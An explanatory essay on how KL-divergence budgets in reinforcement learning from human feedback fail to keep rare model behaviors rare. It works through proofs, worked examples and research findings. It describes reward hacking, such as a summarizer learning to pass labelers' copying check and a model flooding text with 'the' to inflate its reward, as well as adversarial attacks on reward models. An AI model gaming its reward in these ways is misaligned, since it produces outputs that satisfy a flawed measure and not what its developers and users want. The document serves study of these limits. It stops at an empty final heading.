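# How a small KL budget can make a rare behavior near-certain

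## What a KL budget limits

In reinforcement learning, a KL budget is an upper limit on how far training may move a model from an earlier version of itself. The distance is measured by Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which quantifies how much one probability distribution differs from another. Developers of language models set such limits, or add a penalty based on KL divergence, because the reward they train on only approximates what they want. The limit applies to an average over the model's outputs, so it can still allow a large change in a rare behavior. A behavior that the earlier version shows with probability p can become certain at a KL divergence of log(1/p), which is about 21 for a one-in-a-billion behavior.

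### Policies, rewards and the reference

A policy is a rule for choosing actions. A language model's policy, π, is a probability distribution over responses to a prompt. The model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), draws a token, appends it, and repeats. The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so we can treat π as a list of complete responses with a probability for each, and training changes those probabilities.

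*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) applied this method to OpenAI's GPT-2 to improve its summaries. Nobody can write down a formula for a good summary, so the researchers asked people to pick the best of four outputs and trained a second network, the reward model, to predict those picks. Reinforcement learning then made outputs that scored highly on the reward model more probable. After 60,000 human comparisons, the summarizer mostly copied whole sentences from the article. Labelers preferred its summaries even to ones written by humans, but the researchers suspected that some labelers were checking for copying as a quick test of accuracy, in which case the model had learned to pass that test.

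*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured what happens when training optimizes heavily against an imperfect reward. Human labels are expensive, so a large reward model with 6 billion parameters stood in for the humans. The team trained smaller reward models on its scores, optimized a policy against a small one and tracked the large one's score, which they treated as the true score. It rose at first and later fell. For reinforcement learning, the true score fitted the form d(a − b log d), where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, and a and b are constants that depend on the small reward model. The score peaks where log d = a/b − 1, and further optimization against the small model lowers it.

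A developer picks a reference policy, π0, usually the pretrained model or a version of it after supervised training on good examples, and discourages the trained policy from straying far from it. *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, a 2020 paper from OpenAI, says this keeps outputs similar to those the reward model saw in training and deters the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of output. Ziegler and colleagues also relied on closeness to the reference to keep the text coherent and on topic, because their labelers judged only style.

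### Events

Suppose an online shop uses a language model to answer customers who ask where their parcel is, and trains it on customers' ratings. A reply can promise a refund in thousands of ways, and the set of all replies that do so is an event, A. The probability that a single reply from the reference model promises a refund is p = π0(A), the sum of the reference probabilities of the replies in A. After training, this probability becomes q = π(A). Customers like refunds, so q may well be larger than p, even if the shop doesn't want the model to promise them.

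The exact text of any one reply is very improbable, since its probability is a product of dozens of factors. An event that covers many possible replies can still be common. Safety nearly always depends on the event rather than the exact text, because a harmful act is equally harmful in any wording.

For a system that acts in the world, an event can also be defined by the consequences of the system's actions. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) defines an event as a set of possible histories of actions and observations. Its example is the set of histories after which the next action will probably send an email to the White House.

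### Density ratios and their average

For any single response y, the density ratio π(y)/π0(y) gives the factor by which training has multiplied its probability. The KL divergence is the average of the logarithm of this ratio, and the average runs over responses drawn from the trained policy:

KL(π‖π0) = Σ π(y) · log( π(y) / π0(y) ), summed over all responses y.

With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, which equals about 1.44 bits. KL is zero when the two policies are identical and positive otherwise.

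Let the shop's model have only three possible replies.

| Reply | π0 | π | Density ratio | Log of ratio | Contribution to KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives the delivery status | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.8 | −0.223 | −0.134 |
| Asks for the order number | 0.24 | 0.30 | 1.25 | 0.223 | 0.067 |
| Promises a refund | 0.01 | 0.10 | 10 | 2.303 | 0.230 |

Each contribution is the log ratio times the probability under π. The contributions add up to a KL divergence of 0.163 nats, and training has made the refund promise ten times as likely.

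The order of the two policies matters. KL(π0‖π) averages over the reference's replies rather than the trained policy's, so the refund promise has a weight of 0.01, and the total for the same two policies is only 0.091 nats. Developers normally use the version with the trained policy first as a penalty. They cannot sum over every possible text, so they estimate it. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* explains that the usual method is to sample responses from the model in training and take the difference between each response's log-probabilities under the two models. A response with an enormous density ratio therefore adds little to the true KL, and may never appear in the sample, if the trained policy produces it rarely enough.

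A density-ratio cap instead requires π(y) ≤ C · π0(y) for every response, with no averaging. Quantilization, an alternative to ordinary reward maximization, obeys a limit of this kind. A KL budget of 0.2 nats allows the policy in the table, but a cap of C = 5 rules it out because the refund promise could have a probability of at most 0.05. The logarithm of the largest density ratio is called the max-divergence. For the shop's model it is log 10, or 2.3 nats, about fourteen times the KL.

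KL is an average of the log density ratio, so capping the ratio at C guarantees a KL of at most log C. But a KL budget puts no fixed cap on the ratio, and the rarer a response is under the reference, the larger its ratio can become.

### Hard budgets and soft penalties

Under a hard budget, the optimizer looks for the policy with the highest expected reward among those with KL(π‖π0) ≤ B. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) calls a limit of this form the consensus recipe against over-optimization. Its version also averages the KL over prompts, so the policy can far exceed the limit on a few prompts if it stays below the limit on the rest. Unless stated otherwise, B covers one whole response, or one episode for an agent that acts repeatedly.

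A soft penalty sets a price instead. Ziegler and colleagues trained on the modified reward

r(y) − β · log( π(y) / π0(y) ),

whose average is the expected reward minus β times the KL. The coefficient β is the amount of reward that one nat costs.

A policy that is optimal under a KL penalty is also optimal under a hard budget equal to its own KL. Suppose its KL is k nats. If another policy had a higher expected reward with a KL of k or less, it would also score higher under the penalty, so the first policy would not be optimal. *ARES* (2025), a paper on training multimodal reasoning models, uses this duality to treat its KL loss as a budget.

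The developer chooses k directly with a budget, whereas with a penalty k depends on how much reward is available and on chance. Ziegler and colleagues found that runs with the same β but different random seeds sometimes finished at quite different KLs. In some experiments they therefore adjusted β during training to keep the KL near a target. A controller raised β by up to 2 percent per update when the measured KL was above the target, and lowered it by up to the same amount when the KL was below. The target in one of these experiments was 8 nats.

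Cohen and colleagues had more trouble with a fixed KL penalty. In their experiments it was either too weak to restrain the agent once it found a high-reward strategy, or so strong that the agent never learned anything. They instead built a policy network whose KL over an episode could not exceed a set budget, and ran it with budgets of 10 and 20 nats.

Other figures fall in the same range. *Dynamic Multi-Reward Weighting for Multi-Style Controllable Generation* (2024) reports discarding any training run that ended with a KL above 20, because its team associated larger values with repetitive text that exploits the reward. Aouad and colleagues derive similar budgets from theory. They model the true rewards of responses as draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and prove that K nats can raise the expected true reward by at most σ√(2K), which is about 4.5σ for 10 nats. They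 also show that the useful budget grows only with the logarithm of the amount of preference data, so even their largest dataset, 300,000 comparisons, supports a budget on the order of ten nats.

The penalty is widely used, but how much it helps is uncertain. Gao and colleagues found that it acted much like stopping training early. At any given KL, runs with a penalty had no better true score than runs without one. They warned that this finding could depend heavily on their training settings.

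Not all developers still use a KL penalty. Cohen and colleagues wrote in 2024 that all cutting-edge language models were KL-regularized, and in 2026 Lambert still describes a KL penalty against a reference model as part of most training on human feedback. But his *Lecture 10* also lists prominent recipes for reasoning models and tool-using agents that have dropped it, including GLM-5 and the Kimi models from K2 to K3. Part of his explanation is that these models train largely on rewards a program can verify, such as whether an answer is correct, which are much harder to over-optimize than a reward model. Removing the limit does not, however, rule out any behavior that a KL budget would allow.

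### The safety case

People hope that keeping a policy close to the reference will prevent disasters as well as protect the quality of summaries. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) describes the main purpose of the KL penalty as limiting the consequences of errors in the reward. If the reference is a model of ordinary human text, and humans hardly ever do some terrible thing, then a policy near the reference should hardly ever do it either.

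Cohen and colleagues make the case for KL in particular before criticizing it. If the reference gives an outcome zero probability and the trained policy gives it any probability at all, the density ratio is infinite and so is the KL. Any finite budget therefore rules out whatever the reference never does. Cohen and colleagues also write that when very bad outcomes are unlikely but possible under the reference, the method "ensures they remain very unlikely".

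Cohen and colleagues compare KL with total variation distance, which adds up plain differences in probability. Moving 1 percent of the probability onto an outcome adds about 0.01 to this distance, whether the outcome was fairly common before or strictly impossible. They prove that under a total variation limit, the only actions that gain probability are those that maximize the flawed reward, even when the reference is perfectly trustworthy. KL looks attractive by comparison because the same shift at least uses more of the budget when the outcome was rarer.

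The guarantee about impossible outcomes rules out very little for language models. The final layer of a standard model gives every token some positive probability, so hardly any text has a reference probability of exactly zero. More fundamentally, Cohen and colleagues argue that a model trained to imitate people cannot determine with certainty what they would do in a new situation, so it has to leave some probability on acts they would never commit. The trained policy's KL from the humans can therefore be infinite even when its KL from the imitator is zero.

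So the safety case depends almost entirely on outcomes that are unlikely but possible, and the claim that these stay "very unlikely" is not quantified. Gao and colleagues had already remarked in 2022 that small, well-aimed changes to a policy could alter its behavior substantially within a small KL budget. In the shop's case, a sixth of a nat was enough to raise an event's probability from 1 percent to 10 percent. How unlikely must an outcome be under the reference for a budget of 10 or 20 nats to keep it unlikely?

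## Why near-certainty costs about log(1/p) nats

A KL budget of 10 nats is enough to make a behavior certain if the reference policy produces it at least once in 22,000 responses, and 20 nats is enough if it does so at least once in 485 million. These figures come from the fact that a policy that always produces an event A has a KL from the reference of at least log(1/p), where p is the reference probability of A, and that this minimum can be reached. To prove this, we need to find one such policy with a KL of log(1/p) and show that no such policy has a lower one.

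### A policy that reaches certainty

Take the reference policy and discard every response outside A. The remaining responses have a total probability of p, so dividing each of their probabilities by p makes them add up to 1. This gives the reference conditioned on A:

π(y) = π0(y) / p if y is in A, and π(y) = 0 otherwise.

Every response that this policy can produce has the same density ratio, 1/p, so the average log ratio is simply

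KL(π‖π0) = log(1/p).

In the shop's case, 1 percent of the reference's replies include a refund promise. A policy that always includes one, and otherwise follows the reference, has a KL from the reference of log 100, or about 4.6 nats.

This identity is standard in probability theory. Kozma and Samotij (2021), in *Lower tails via relative entropy*, start from it to estimate the probability that a random graph contains unusually few triangles. It lets them write that probability in terms of a KL divergence, which they can then break into parts. *Amortized Cell-Probe Lower Bounds for Dynamic Boolean Problems* (2026) uses the same quantity to bound how much uncertainty conditioning on an event of known probability can remove.

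The logarithm keeps the cost low even for very rare events.

| Reference probability p | KL for certainty, log(1/p) | Equally unlikely run of heads |
|---|---|---|
| One in a thousand | 6.9 nats | 10 tosses |
| One in a million | 13.8 nats | 20 tosses |
| One in a billion | 20.7 nats | 30 tosses |
| One in a trillion | 27.6 nats | 40 tosses |

Thirty fair coin tosses all land heads with a probability of about one in a billion. A coin with heads on both sides raises the probability of heads on each toss from 1/2 to 1, so each toss has a density ratio of 2 and adds log 2, or 0.69 nats, to the KL. Thirty tosses add up to 20.8 nats. Making a one-in-a-billion event certain therefore requires no more KL than fixing the results of thirty coin tosses.

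KL doesn't measure how hard the new policy is to find. One way to sample from the conditioned policy is to draw responses from the reference until one falls in A, which takes a billion draws on average when p is one in a billion. Making the event ten times rarer multiplies the number of draws by ten but adds only 2.3 nats to the KL. This calculation doesn't show whether reinforcement learning would find such a policy.

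These figures are for a single prompt. If the KL budget is averaged over prompts, it takes only 0.21 nats to make a one-in-a-billion behavior certain on one prompt in a hundred and leave the policy unchanged on the rest.

### Why no policy can do it for less

Suppose a trained policy produces A with probability q. Sort all responses into two bins, "A" and "not A", and ignore every other difference between them. The trained policy fills the bins with probabilities q and 1−q, and the reference fills them with p and 1−p. The KL between these two-bin distributions is

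d(q‖p) = q · log( q/p ) + (1−q) · log( (1−q)/(1−p) ).

Merging outputs in this way cannot raise the KL, so KL(π‖π0) ≥ d(q‖p) for the full policies. This is a case of the data-processing inequality, which holds for any way of summarizing outputs.

The proof uses the log-sum inequality. Take positive numbers a₁, a₂, … with total a, and b₁, b₂, … with total b. Then

Σ aᵢ · log( aᵢ/bᵢ ) ≥ a · log( a/b ).

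To see why, define xᵢ = (a · bᵢ)/(b · aᵢ). The left side minus the right side equals −Σ aᵢ · log xᵢ. Since log x is never more than x − 1, this difference is at least Σ aᵢ(1 − xᵢ) = a − a = 0. Equality requires every xᵢ to be 1, which means that all the ratios aᵢ/bᵢ are the same. (Terms with aᵢ = 0 add nothing to the left side and can only help the inequality.)

Let the aᵢ be the trained policy's probabilities for the responses in A, and let the bᵢ be the reference's probabilities for the same responses. By the inequality, these responses contribute at least q · log(q/p) to the KL. By the same inequality, the responses outside A contribute at least (1−q) · log((1−q)/(1−p)). These two lower bounds add up to d(q‖p), so the KL is at least d(q‖p).

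When q = 1, the second term is zero and the first is log(1/p). The conditioned policy has exactly this KL, so it has the lowest KL of any policy that always produces A.

Near-certainty requires almost as much KL divergence as certainty. For p = 10⁻⁹ and q = 0.99, the first term is 20.51 and the second is −0.05, for a total of 20.46 nats, only 0.26 nats less than certainty requires. *On Global Joint Lower Bounds in Zeroth-Order Nonconvex Optimization* (2026) shows that d(q‖p) is never less than q · log(1/p) − log 2. For a rare event it is also never noticeably more than q · log(1/p), so this product is correct to within 0.7 nats. The required KL divergence is therefore roughly proportional to q, which is why budgets well below log(1/p) can still allow substantial probabilities.

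The lower bound holds even when the classifier used to detect A makes mistakes. *Tight simulation of a distribution using conditional samples* (2025) states the data-processing inequality in a form that also covers random summaries, such as this classifier's labels. If the classifier flags one in a thousand of the reference policy's replies and half of the trained policy's, the KL between the policies must be at least d(0.5‖0.001), or 2.76 nats. This is true however often the classifier is wrong, as long as its chance of flagging a given reply doesn't depend on which policy wrote it.

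### What a particular instance adds

The two-bin calculation ignores how the trained policy spreads its probability within A. To account for this, write the probability of a response in A as the probability of A times the probability of that response given A. The density ratio is then q/p times a second ratio, which compares the two policies after conditioning both on A. The same step works outside A. Taking logarithms and averaging gives the chain rule:

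KL(π‖π0) = d(q‖p) + q · KL inside A + (1−q) · KL outside A.

"KL inside A" is the KL between the two policies conditioned on A, and "KL outside A" is the KL between them conditioned on the remaining responses. Neither can be negative, and both are zero when the trained policy keeps the reference's proportions within each bin. The policy with the lowest KL for π(A) = q therefore multiplies the probability of every response in A by q/p and of every other response by (1−q)/(1−p). Csiszár (2006) uses the same construction with any finite number of bins in *A simple proof of Sanov's theorem*, and notes that its KL equals the KL between the merged distributions.

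The shop's trained policy raised refund promises from 1 percent to 10 percent at a KL of 0.163 nats. The minimum KL for that increase is d(0.10‖0.01), or 0.144 nats. The other 0.019 nats came from a change in the replies without a refund promise, where the model now asked for the order number more often relative to giving the delivery status. The minimum-KL policy would have kept that ratio the same, giving the status in 68 percent of all replies and asking for the order number in 22 percent.

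The lowest-KL policy therefore produces the rare behavior in the same way the reference does. If the reference's few refund promises mostly come in long, apologetic replies, such replies become common too, at no extra KL. Someone who saw only the replies that promise refunds could not tell which policy produced them.

Making a model always produce one particular instance of a rare event requires a larger KL divergence than making it always produce some instance. Suppose a one-in-a-billion event consists of a million equally likely texts. It takes 20.7 nats to always produce some text in the event, and another log(1,000,000), or 13.8 nats, to always produce the same one, for a total of 34.5 nats.

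In an extreme example, Kwa and colleagues searched for token sequences that the reward model Starling 7B-alpha would score highly. The highest-scoring sequence they found had a log-probability of about −1,340 nats under the language model Llama 2-chat. A policy that produced this sequence 1 percent of the time and otherwise copied Llama 2-chat would have a KL of about 13.35 nats. The same KL could make certain any event that occurs in one of every 630,000 Llama 2-chat responses. Kwa and colleagues also note that conditioning on high reward would gain far more reward for the same KL.

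So a developer cannot judge whether a behavior is within the budget from the improbability of one example of it.

### The same cost under a density-ratio cap

One might expect certainty to be more expensive under a measure that pays more attention to large density ratios than KL does. The Rényi divergences are a family of such measures, with an order α that determines how much weight large ratios receive:

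D_α(π‖π0) = 1/(α−1) · log Σ π(y)^α · π0(y)^(1−α).

As α approaches 1, this becomes the KL divergence. As α goes to infinity, it becomes the max-divergence.

For the reference conditioned on A, all of these Rényi divergences equal log(1/p). *Rényi Divergence and Kullback-Leibler Divergence* (van Erven and Harremoës, 2012) gives this as its first example. Substituting π(y) = π0(y)/p turns each term of the sum into p^(−α) · π0(y). The reference probabilities in A add up to p, so the sum is p^(1−α), and its logarithm is (α−1) · log(1/p). The factor 1/(α−1) in front of the logarithm cancels α−1 and leaves log(1/p). Higher orders give more weight to larger density ratios, but the order makes no difference here because every response in A has the same ratio, 1/p.

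No other policy that always produces A has a lower divergence from the reference under any of these measures. Van Erven and Harremoës show that the Rényi divergence never decreases as the order rises, so a lower bound at the lowest order, α = 0, holds at every order. At α = 0, the divergence is the negative log of the total reference probability of the responses the trained policy can produce. If these all lie in A, their reference probability is at most p, so the divergence is at least log(1/p).

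A density-ratio cap C allows A to become certain whenever C is at least 1/p. A developer who replaces a KL budget of 21 nats with a max-divergence limit of 21 nats gets no extra protection against a one-in-a-billion event becoming certain, because the policy that makes it certain satisfies both limits. A cap can control that event better than a KL budget only if C is below 1/p, where it keeps the event's probability at or below C · p.

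This is compatible with evidence that stricter divergences can help. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) prove in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* that Rényi limits of order above 1 can bound the reward in cases where a KL limit does not. In those cases, a policy gains enormous reward from extreme outcomes that it produces only occasionally. Its density ratios are then far from constant, so the order of the divergence matters.

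### The connection to large deviations

Large-deviation theory studies how quickly the probability of an unusual average shrinks as the sample grows. If we draw n independent responses from the reference, the probability that all of them fall in A is pⁿ = exp(−n · log(1/p)). This probability decays exponentially in n at rate log(1/p), which is also the KL divergence needed to make A certain.

Sanov's theorem, which dates from 1957, extends this from "all of them" to any convex set E of distributions. Polyanskiy and Wu (2023), in their textbook *Information Theory*, give it in this form: under regularity conditions, the probability that the observed frequencies fall in E is

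exp( −n · min KL(Q‖π0) + o(n) ),

where the minimum is over the distributions Q in E, and o(n) is an error that becomes negligible relative to n. If E contains every distribution that gives A a probability of at least q, for some q above p, the minimum is d(q‖p). The KL needed to raise the event's probability to q is therefore also the rate at which the reference becomes less likely to show A that often by luck.

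Events of this kind also have a bound without the error term. Kozma and Samotij give a short proof that a binomial count with success probability p is at or below nq with probability at most exp(−n · d(q‖p)), for q below p. Counting the responses outside A instead gives the matching bound for unusually high counts. For the shop, the probability that the reference promises a refund in at least 10 of 100 replies is therefore at most exp(−14.4), or about 5 in 10 million.

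The policy found above, which multiplies probabilities by q/p inside A and by (1−q)/(1−p) outside, has the smallest KL from the reference of any distribution in E. Information theorists call it the I-projection of the reference onto E. Polyanskiy and Wu show that, for any other policy with the same q, the KL from the reference equals the KL from the I-projection plus the I-projection's KL from the reference. This is usually called the Pythagorean identity because it resembles Pythagoras' theorem, with KL in place of squared distance. For the shop's policy, the two parts are the 0.019 and 0.144 nats from the chain rule.

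Csiszár (1984), in *Sanov Property, Generalized I-Projection and a Conditional Limit Theorem*, studied how samples are distributed given that their frequencies fall in a set such as E. If a long run of reference responses happens to contain A at least a fraction q of the time, each response in the run is distributed approximately as if it came from the I-projection. The trained policy that reaches q with the smallest KL divergence from the reference therefore behaves much like the untrained reference does in such an unlikely run.

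## What a budget smaller than log(1/p) still allows

A policy with a KL budget below log(1/p) can't make a behavior certain, but it can still make it common. If the behavior starts at one in a billion, certainty takes 20.7 nats, while 10 nats are enough for the policy to show it in 52 percent of its responses.

### Showing the behavior some of the time

Suppose that with probability λ we sample a response from the reference conditioned on A, and otherwise we sample from the unchanged reference. The resulting policy produces A with probability q = λ + (1−λ)p, which is close to λ when A is rare.

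This mixture multiplies the probability of every response in A by q/p, and that of every other response by 1−λ, which equals (1−q)/(1−p). It is therefore the lowest-KL policy for that q, and its KL is d(q‖p). For an event with p = 10⁻⁹, the costs are:

| Probability after training, q | KL from the reference | Increase in the event's probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.013 nats | 1 million times |
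| 1% | 0.15 nats | 10 million times |
| 10% | 1.75 nats | 100 million times |
| 50% | 9.67 nats | 500 million times |
| 90% | 18.3 nats | 900 million times |
| 100% | 20.7 nats | 1 billion times |

Small values of q require little KL because KL weights each log ratio by how often the trained policy produces the response. At q = 1 percent, the log ratio inside A is log(10⁷), or 16.1 nats, but with a weight of 0.01 it contributes only 0.16 nats. The other 99 percent of responses have a density ratio of 0.99 and reduce the total by 0.01 nats.

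The online shop's model had a KL of 0.163 nats after training raised refund promises from 1 percent to 10 percent. The same KL could have raised the probability of a one-in-a-billion reply to about 1.1 percent.

### A limit on q that grows with the budget

To see what a given budget allows in general, we can write the two-bin formula as

d(q‖p) = q · log(1/p) + (1−q) · log( 1/(1−p) ) − H(q),

where H(q) = −q · log q − (1−q) · log(1−q) is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability q. The middle term is never negative, and the entropy is at most log 2, which a fair coin reaches. This gives the earlier lower bound on the KL, q · log(1/p) − log 2. If the budget is B, then

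q ≤ (B + log 2) / log(1/p).

Gerchinovitz, Ménard and Stoltz derive this bound in the same way in *Fano's inequality for random variables* (2017). It is the simplest of a family of results that statisticians use to show that no method can reliably pick the correct hypothesis out of many when the data contain too little information.

The mixture combines a policy with a KL of log(1/p) and a policy with a KL of zero. KL is convex, so the mixture's KL is at most the weighted average, λ · log(1/p). A budget B below log(1/p) therefore always allows a q of at least B / log(1/p).

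For a one-in-a-billion event, these two limits are only 3.3 percentage points apart. The largest possible q grows roughly in proportion to the budget, by about 5 percentage points per nat. The upper limit is loose for very small budgets, where log 2 is larger than B. At 0.15 nats, it gives 4 percent, while the exact formula gives 1 percent.

### How rare an event must be to stay rare

We can now test the claim by Cohen and colleagues that a KL limit keeps unlikely disasters very unlikely.

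Suppose a developer has a budget of 20 nats and wants a guarantee that a harmful event will occur in at most 1 percent of responses. Solving d(0.01‖p) = 20 gives log(1/p) ≈ 2,006, so the event's reference probability must be no more than about 10⁻⁸⁷¹. This is the probability that 2,900 fair coin tosses all land heads. The requirement is much stricter for a lower target, and a smaller budget helps less than one might hope:

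| Budget | Largest p that keeps q at or below 1% | Largest p that keeps q at or below 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 nat | 10⁻⁴⁶ | 10⁻⁴³⁸ |
| 10 nats | 10⁻⁴³⁷ | 10⁻⁴³⁴⁶ |
| 20 nats | 10⁻⁸⁷¹ | 10⁻⁸⁶⁸⁹ |

No one could confirm by sampling that a behavior is this rare.

Making the reference safer also helps only a little, because the allowed q depends on the logarithm of p. If a developer made a one-in-a-billion behavior a thousand times rarer in the reference, the maximum probability allowed by a 10-nat budget would fall only from 52 percent to 39 percent.

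So the claim by Cohen and colleagues is false for the budgets of 10 and 20 nats in their own experiment, unless "unlikely" means far rarer than one in a billion. A tiny budget keeps a one-in-a-billion event uncommon in absolute terms, but even 0.001 nats would allow it to occur almost once in 10,000 responses, nearly 100,000 times as often as under the reference.

### Budgets averaged over prompts

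A KL limit can apply to each prompt separately or to the average over prompts. Zhang and colleagues use a separate limit for every prompt in their theory, but their training objective subtracts a penalty averaged over prompts. The standard objective in *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) does the same.

If each prompt has its own KL limit of 0.1 nats, a one-in-a-billion behavior can reach a probability of at most 0.7 percent on any prompt. When the limit applies only to the average across prompts, the policy can make the behavior certain on about 0.5 percent of them if it matches the reference on the rest, since certainty takes log(1/p) = 20.7 nats per prompt and 0.1/20.7 is about 0.005.

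By concentrating the KL on a particular kind of prompt, the policy can show the behavior every time that kind of prompt appears, but the behavior does not become more frequent overall. Gerchinovitz and colleagues prove that the linear bound on q still holds if we replace q, p and the KL with their averages over many pairs of distributions. Here, each prompt gives one pair. Spreading the KL evenly would produce the behavior in 0.7 percent of all responses instead of 0.5 percent.

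Making the shop's model certain to promise a refund in reply to a message takes 4.6 nats. A budget that averages 0.1 nats per message would let the model always promise a refund on 2.2 percent of messages. These might be all the messages in which a customer threatens to leave a bad review.

A developer who measures the KL on a small set of prompts may miss a change that affects only a small fraction of prompts. Zhang and colleagues evaluate their policies on 128 held-out prompts. If a policy has changed on only 0.5 percent of prompts, a random set of 128 contains none of them about 53 percent of the time, and the measured KL is then zero.

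### Repeated use

Most budgets apply to one response, but people use a deployed model many times. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, calculate the probability that a behavior occurs at least once over n queries, with one response to each. If query i produces the behavior with probability qᵢ, this aggregate risk is

1 − (1−q₁)(1−q₂)…(1−qₙ).

If a behavior has a 1 percent chance of appearing in each response, the probability that it appears at least once in 300 responses is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or 95 percent. Raising a one-in-a-billion behavior to 1 percent takes a KL of 0.15 nats per response. Under the reference, the probability of seeing it at least once in 300 responses would be about 3 in 10 million.

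The KL needed per response shrinks as the number of responses grows. Over a million responses, a probability of 3 in a million per response gives the same 95 percent risk. Raising a one-in-a-billion behavior to that probability takes about 0.00002 nats per response, far less than any budget in use. The reference would have a 0.1 percent chance of producing the behavior at least once in the same million responses.

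Jones and colleagues point out that evaluation sets typically contain hundreds or thousands of queries, while deployed models process billions a day. They estimate the risk at deployment from a small test. For each query, they estimate the probability that the model produces the behavior, rather than recording whether one sampled response shows it. They then fit a curve to the ten queries with the highest probabilities and extrapolate to a larger number of queries.

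Jones and colleagues tested this method on requests for instructions for making dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the highest probability among 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value in 86 percent of cases. This kind of test measures the trained policy's behavior directly, so it can reveal risks that a KL figure would not. But it assumes that the test queries come from the same distribution as deployment queries, and the researchers found that much of the risk often comes from the few queries with the highest probabilities. If a policy changes only on prompts that the test set does not represent, the forecast will not reflect the change.

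### When rare responses have extreme rewards

An event that stays rare can still dominate the average reward if its own reward is large enough. Kwa and colleagues prove that in some cases a policy can reach any expected reward with a KL arbitrarily close to zero.

Their result depends on how quickly very high rewards become rare under the reference. A reward distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding x falls more slowly than any exponential, meaning that e^(ax) times that probability goes to infinity as x grows, for every a > 0. Their first theorem applies to any heavy-tailed reference distribution with a finite mean. For any target M and any ε > 0, there is another distribution with a mean above M and a KL divergence from the reference below ε.

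The proof uses the mixture from the beginning of this section. We shift the rewards so that their mean under the reference is zero, and let A be the event that the reward exceeds a threshold t. We then raise the probability of A from p to q = c/t, where c is the desired gain in expected reward. Each response in A has a reward above t, so in the limit of large t these responses add at least t · c/t = c to the expected reward.

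The KL is at most (c/t) · log(1/p). For a heavy-tailed distribution and any a > 0, log(1/p) is less than a · t once t is large enough, so the KL is less than a · c. Since a can be arbitrarily small, the KL goes to zero as the threshold t rises, but the gain in reward does not.

For example, suppose the reward exceeds t with probability 1/t³ under the reference, and we want to raise the expected reward by at least 100. With a threshold of one million, p = 10⁻¹⁸, and we raise the probability of exceeding the threshold to one in 10,000. This takes about 0.003 nats. With a threshold of one billion, p = 10⁻²⁷, and we raise the probability to one in 10 million, which takes less than 0.000005 nats.

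This doesn't work if the probability of exceeding t is e^(−t). Then log(1/p) equals t and the KL approaches c instead of zero, so a gain of 100 takes about 100 nats with this construction. Kwa and colleagues prove in their second theorem that under any light-tailed reference distribution, a limit on the KL also limits the expected reward, and the possible gain goes to zero with the KL. For example, Aouad and colleagues proved a limit of σ√(2K) for normally distributed rewards.

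A third theorem extends the first to language models. It constructs a new policy by multiplying the original probability of each complete response by a factor that depends only on the response's reward, so the KL divergence between the two policies is no larger than that between their reward distributions. A real model with a length limit has finitely many responses and therefore a maximum reward, so its rewards can't strictly be heavy-tailed. Kwa and colleagues treat them as heavy-tailed if they reach large enough values and fit a heavy-tailed distribution over that range.

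They apply these theorems to a reward that is the sum of true utility and an error. If the error makes the reward heavy-tailed but the true utility is light-tailed, a policy with KL near zero can have enormous expected reward but almost no more true utility than the reference. They call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

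The result could be worse than no improvement. *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty*, a post that presents the same research, notes that if true utility is also heavy-tailed, a small KL divergence guarantees nothing about its average, which could even go to minus infinity. A disaster that occurs in one response in 10 million can outweigh all the other responses if it is bad enough.

The post also argues that these policies would be hard to recognize from their outputs, because they nearly always behave like the reference. A commenter objected that a policy would have to encounter the extreme rewards during training to learn to pursue them, and that developers could easily spot such outliers. The post's writer accepted this criticism as fair and changed "impossible" to "difficult" in the post, but remained concerned about future training methods that developers cannot inspect so easily.

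### Where a KL limit does protect

Kwa and colleagues then tested whether real reward models have heavy tails. They had a small reward model based on Pythia 1.4B and the larger Starling 7B-alpha each score 30,000 sequences of random tokens. Starling also scored 16,000 sequences that Llama 2-chat had generated. The small model's rewards looked approximately normally distributed, as did Starling's rewards for Llama's text. Starling's rewards for random tokens were ambiguous, but Kwa and colleagues consider the results on Llama's text more relevant because a language model is a more realistic reference than random tokens.

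Random samples give little information about the extreme tail, so the researchers also searched for high-scoring token sequences with an algorithm designed to find adversarial inputs. The best sequence they found has a log-probability near −1,340, so producing it 1 percent of the time takes 13.35 nats. Its reward was only 2.24.

Kwa and colleagues report a resulting gain in average reward of 0.02571. This is 1 percent of the difference between the sequence's reward, 2.2377, and −0.3329, which must be Llama's average reward, although their printed formula omits the minus sign. If the average were positive, the gain would be 0.019, which is also negligible. At this rate, the sequence would have to score 100 points above Llama's average to raise the average reward by one point, but it scores only 2.6 points above. If the rewards are normally distributed, 13.35 nats could instead raise the average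 by up to 5.2 standard deviations.

A KL limit therefore protects against a single, extremely improbable output with a modest reward. An optimizer can gain much more reward from the same KL in other ways, and even a budget of 20 nats would allow this sequence in only about 1.5 percent of responses. The protection is weaker against a class of nonsense that the reward model scores highly, since the class is more probable than any one of its members. Kwa and colleagues searched only a small part of the more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible sequences, so a better search might find much higher rewards.

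To test what happens when the tails are heavy, the researchers trained Pythia 1B on a reward with an artificial error that depended on how often the word "the" appeared. The training code adjusted the KL penalty to aim for a KL divergence of 0.5. Midway through training, the model wrote reasonable text with slightly more uses of "the" than usual. Later it filled its responses with the word, and the reward exceeded a billion. The researchers note that limiting the size of individual rewards would have prevented this.

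Zhang and colleagues agree that common open reward models often look light-tailed on ordinary prompts. But they trained a policy to attack a reward model by sending it token sequences without the prompt and without first converting them to text. With a KL penalty, this produced rewards with heavier tails than a normal distribution. The attacked model's reward kept rising with the KL, while the score from a separate reward model rose at first and then fell. Penalties based on higher-order Rényi divergences reduced both problems. Light tails on ordinary text therefore don't show that a reward model will stay light-tailed once a policy optimizes against it.

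### What the theorems assume

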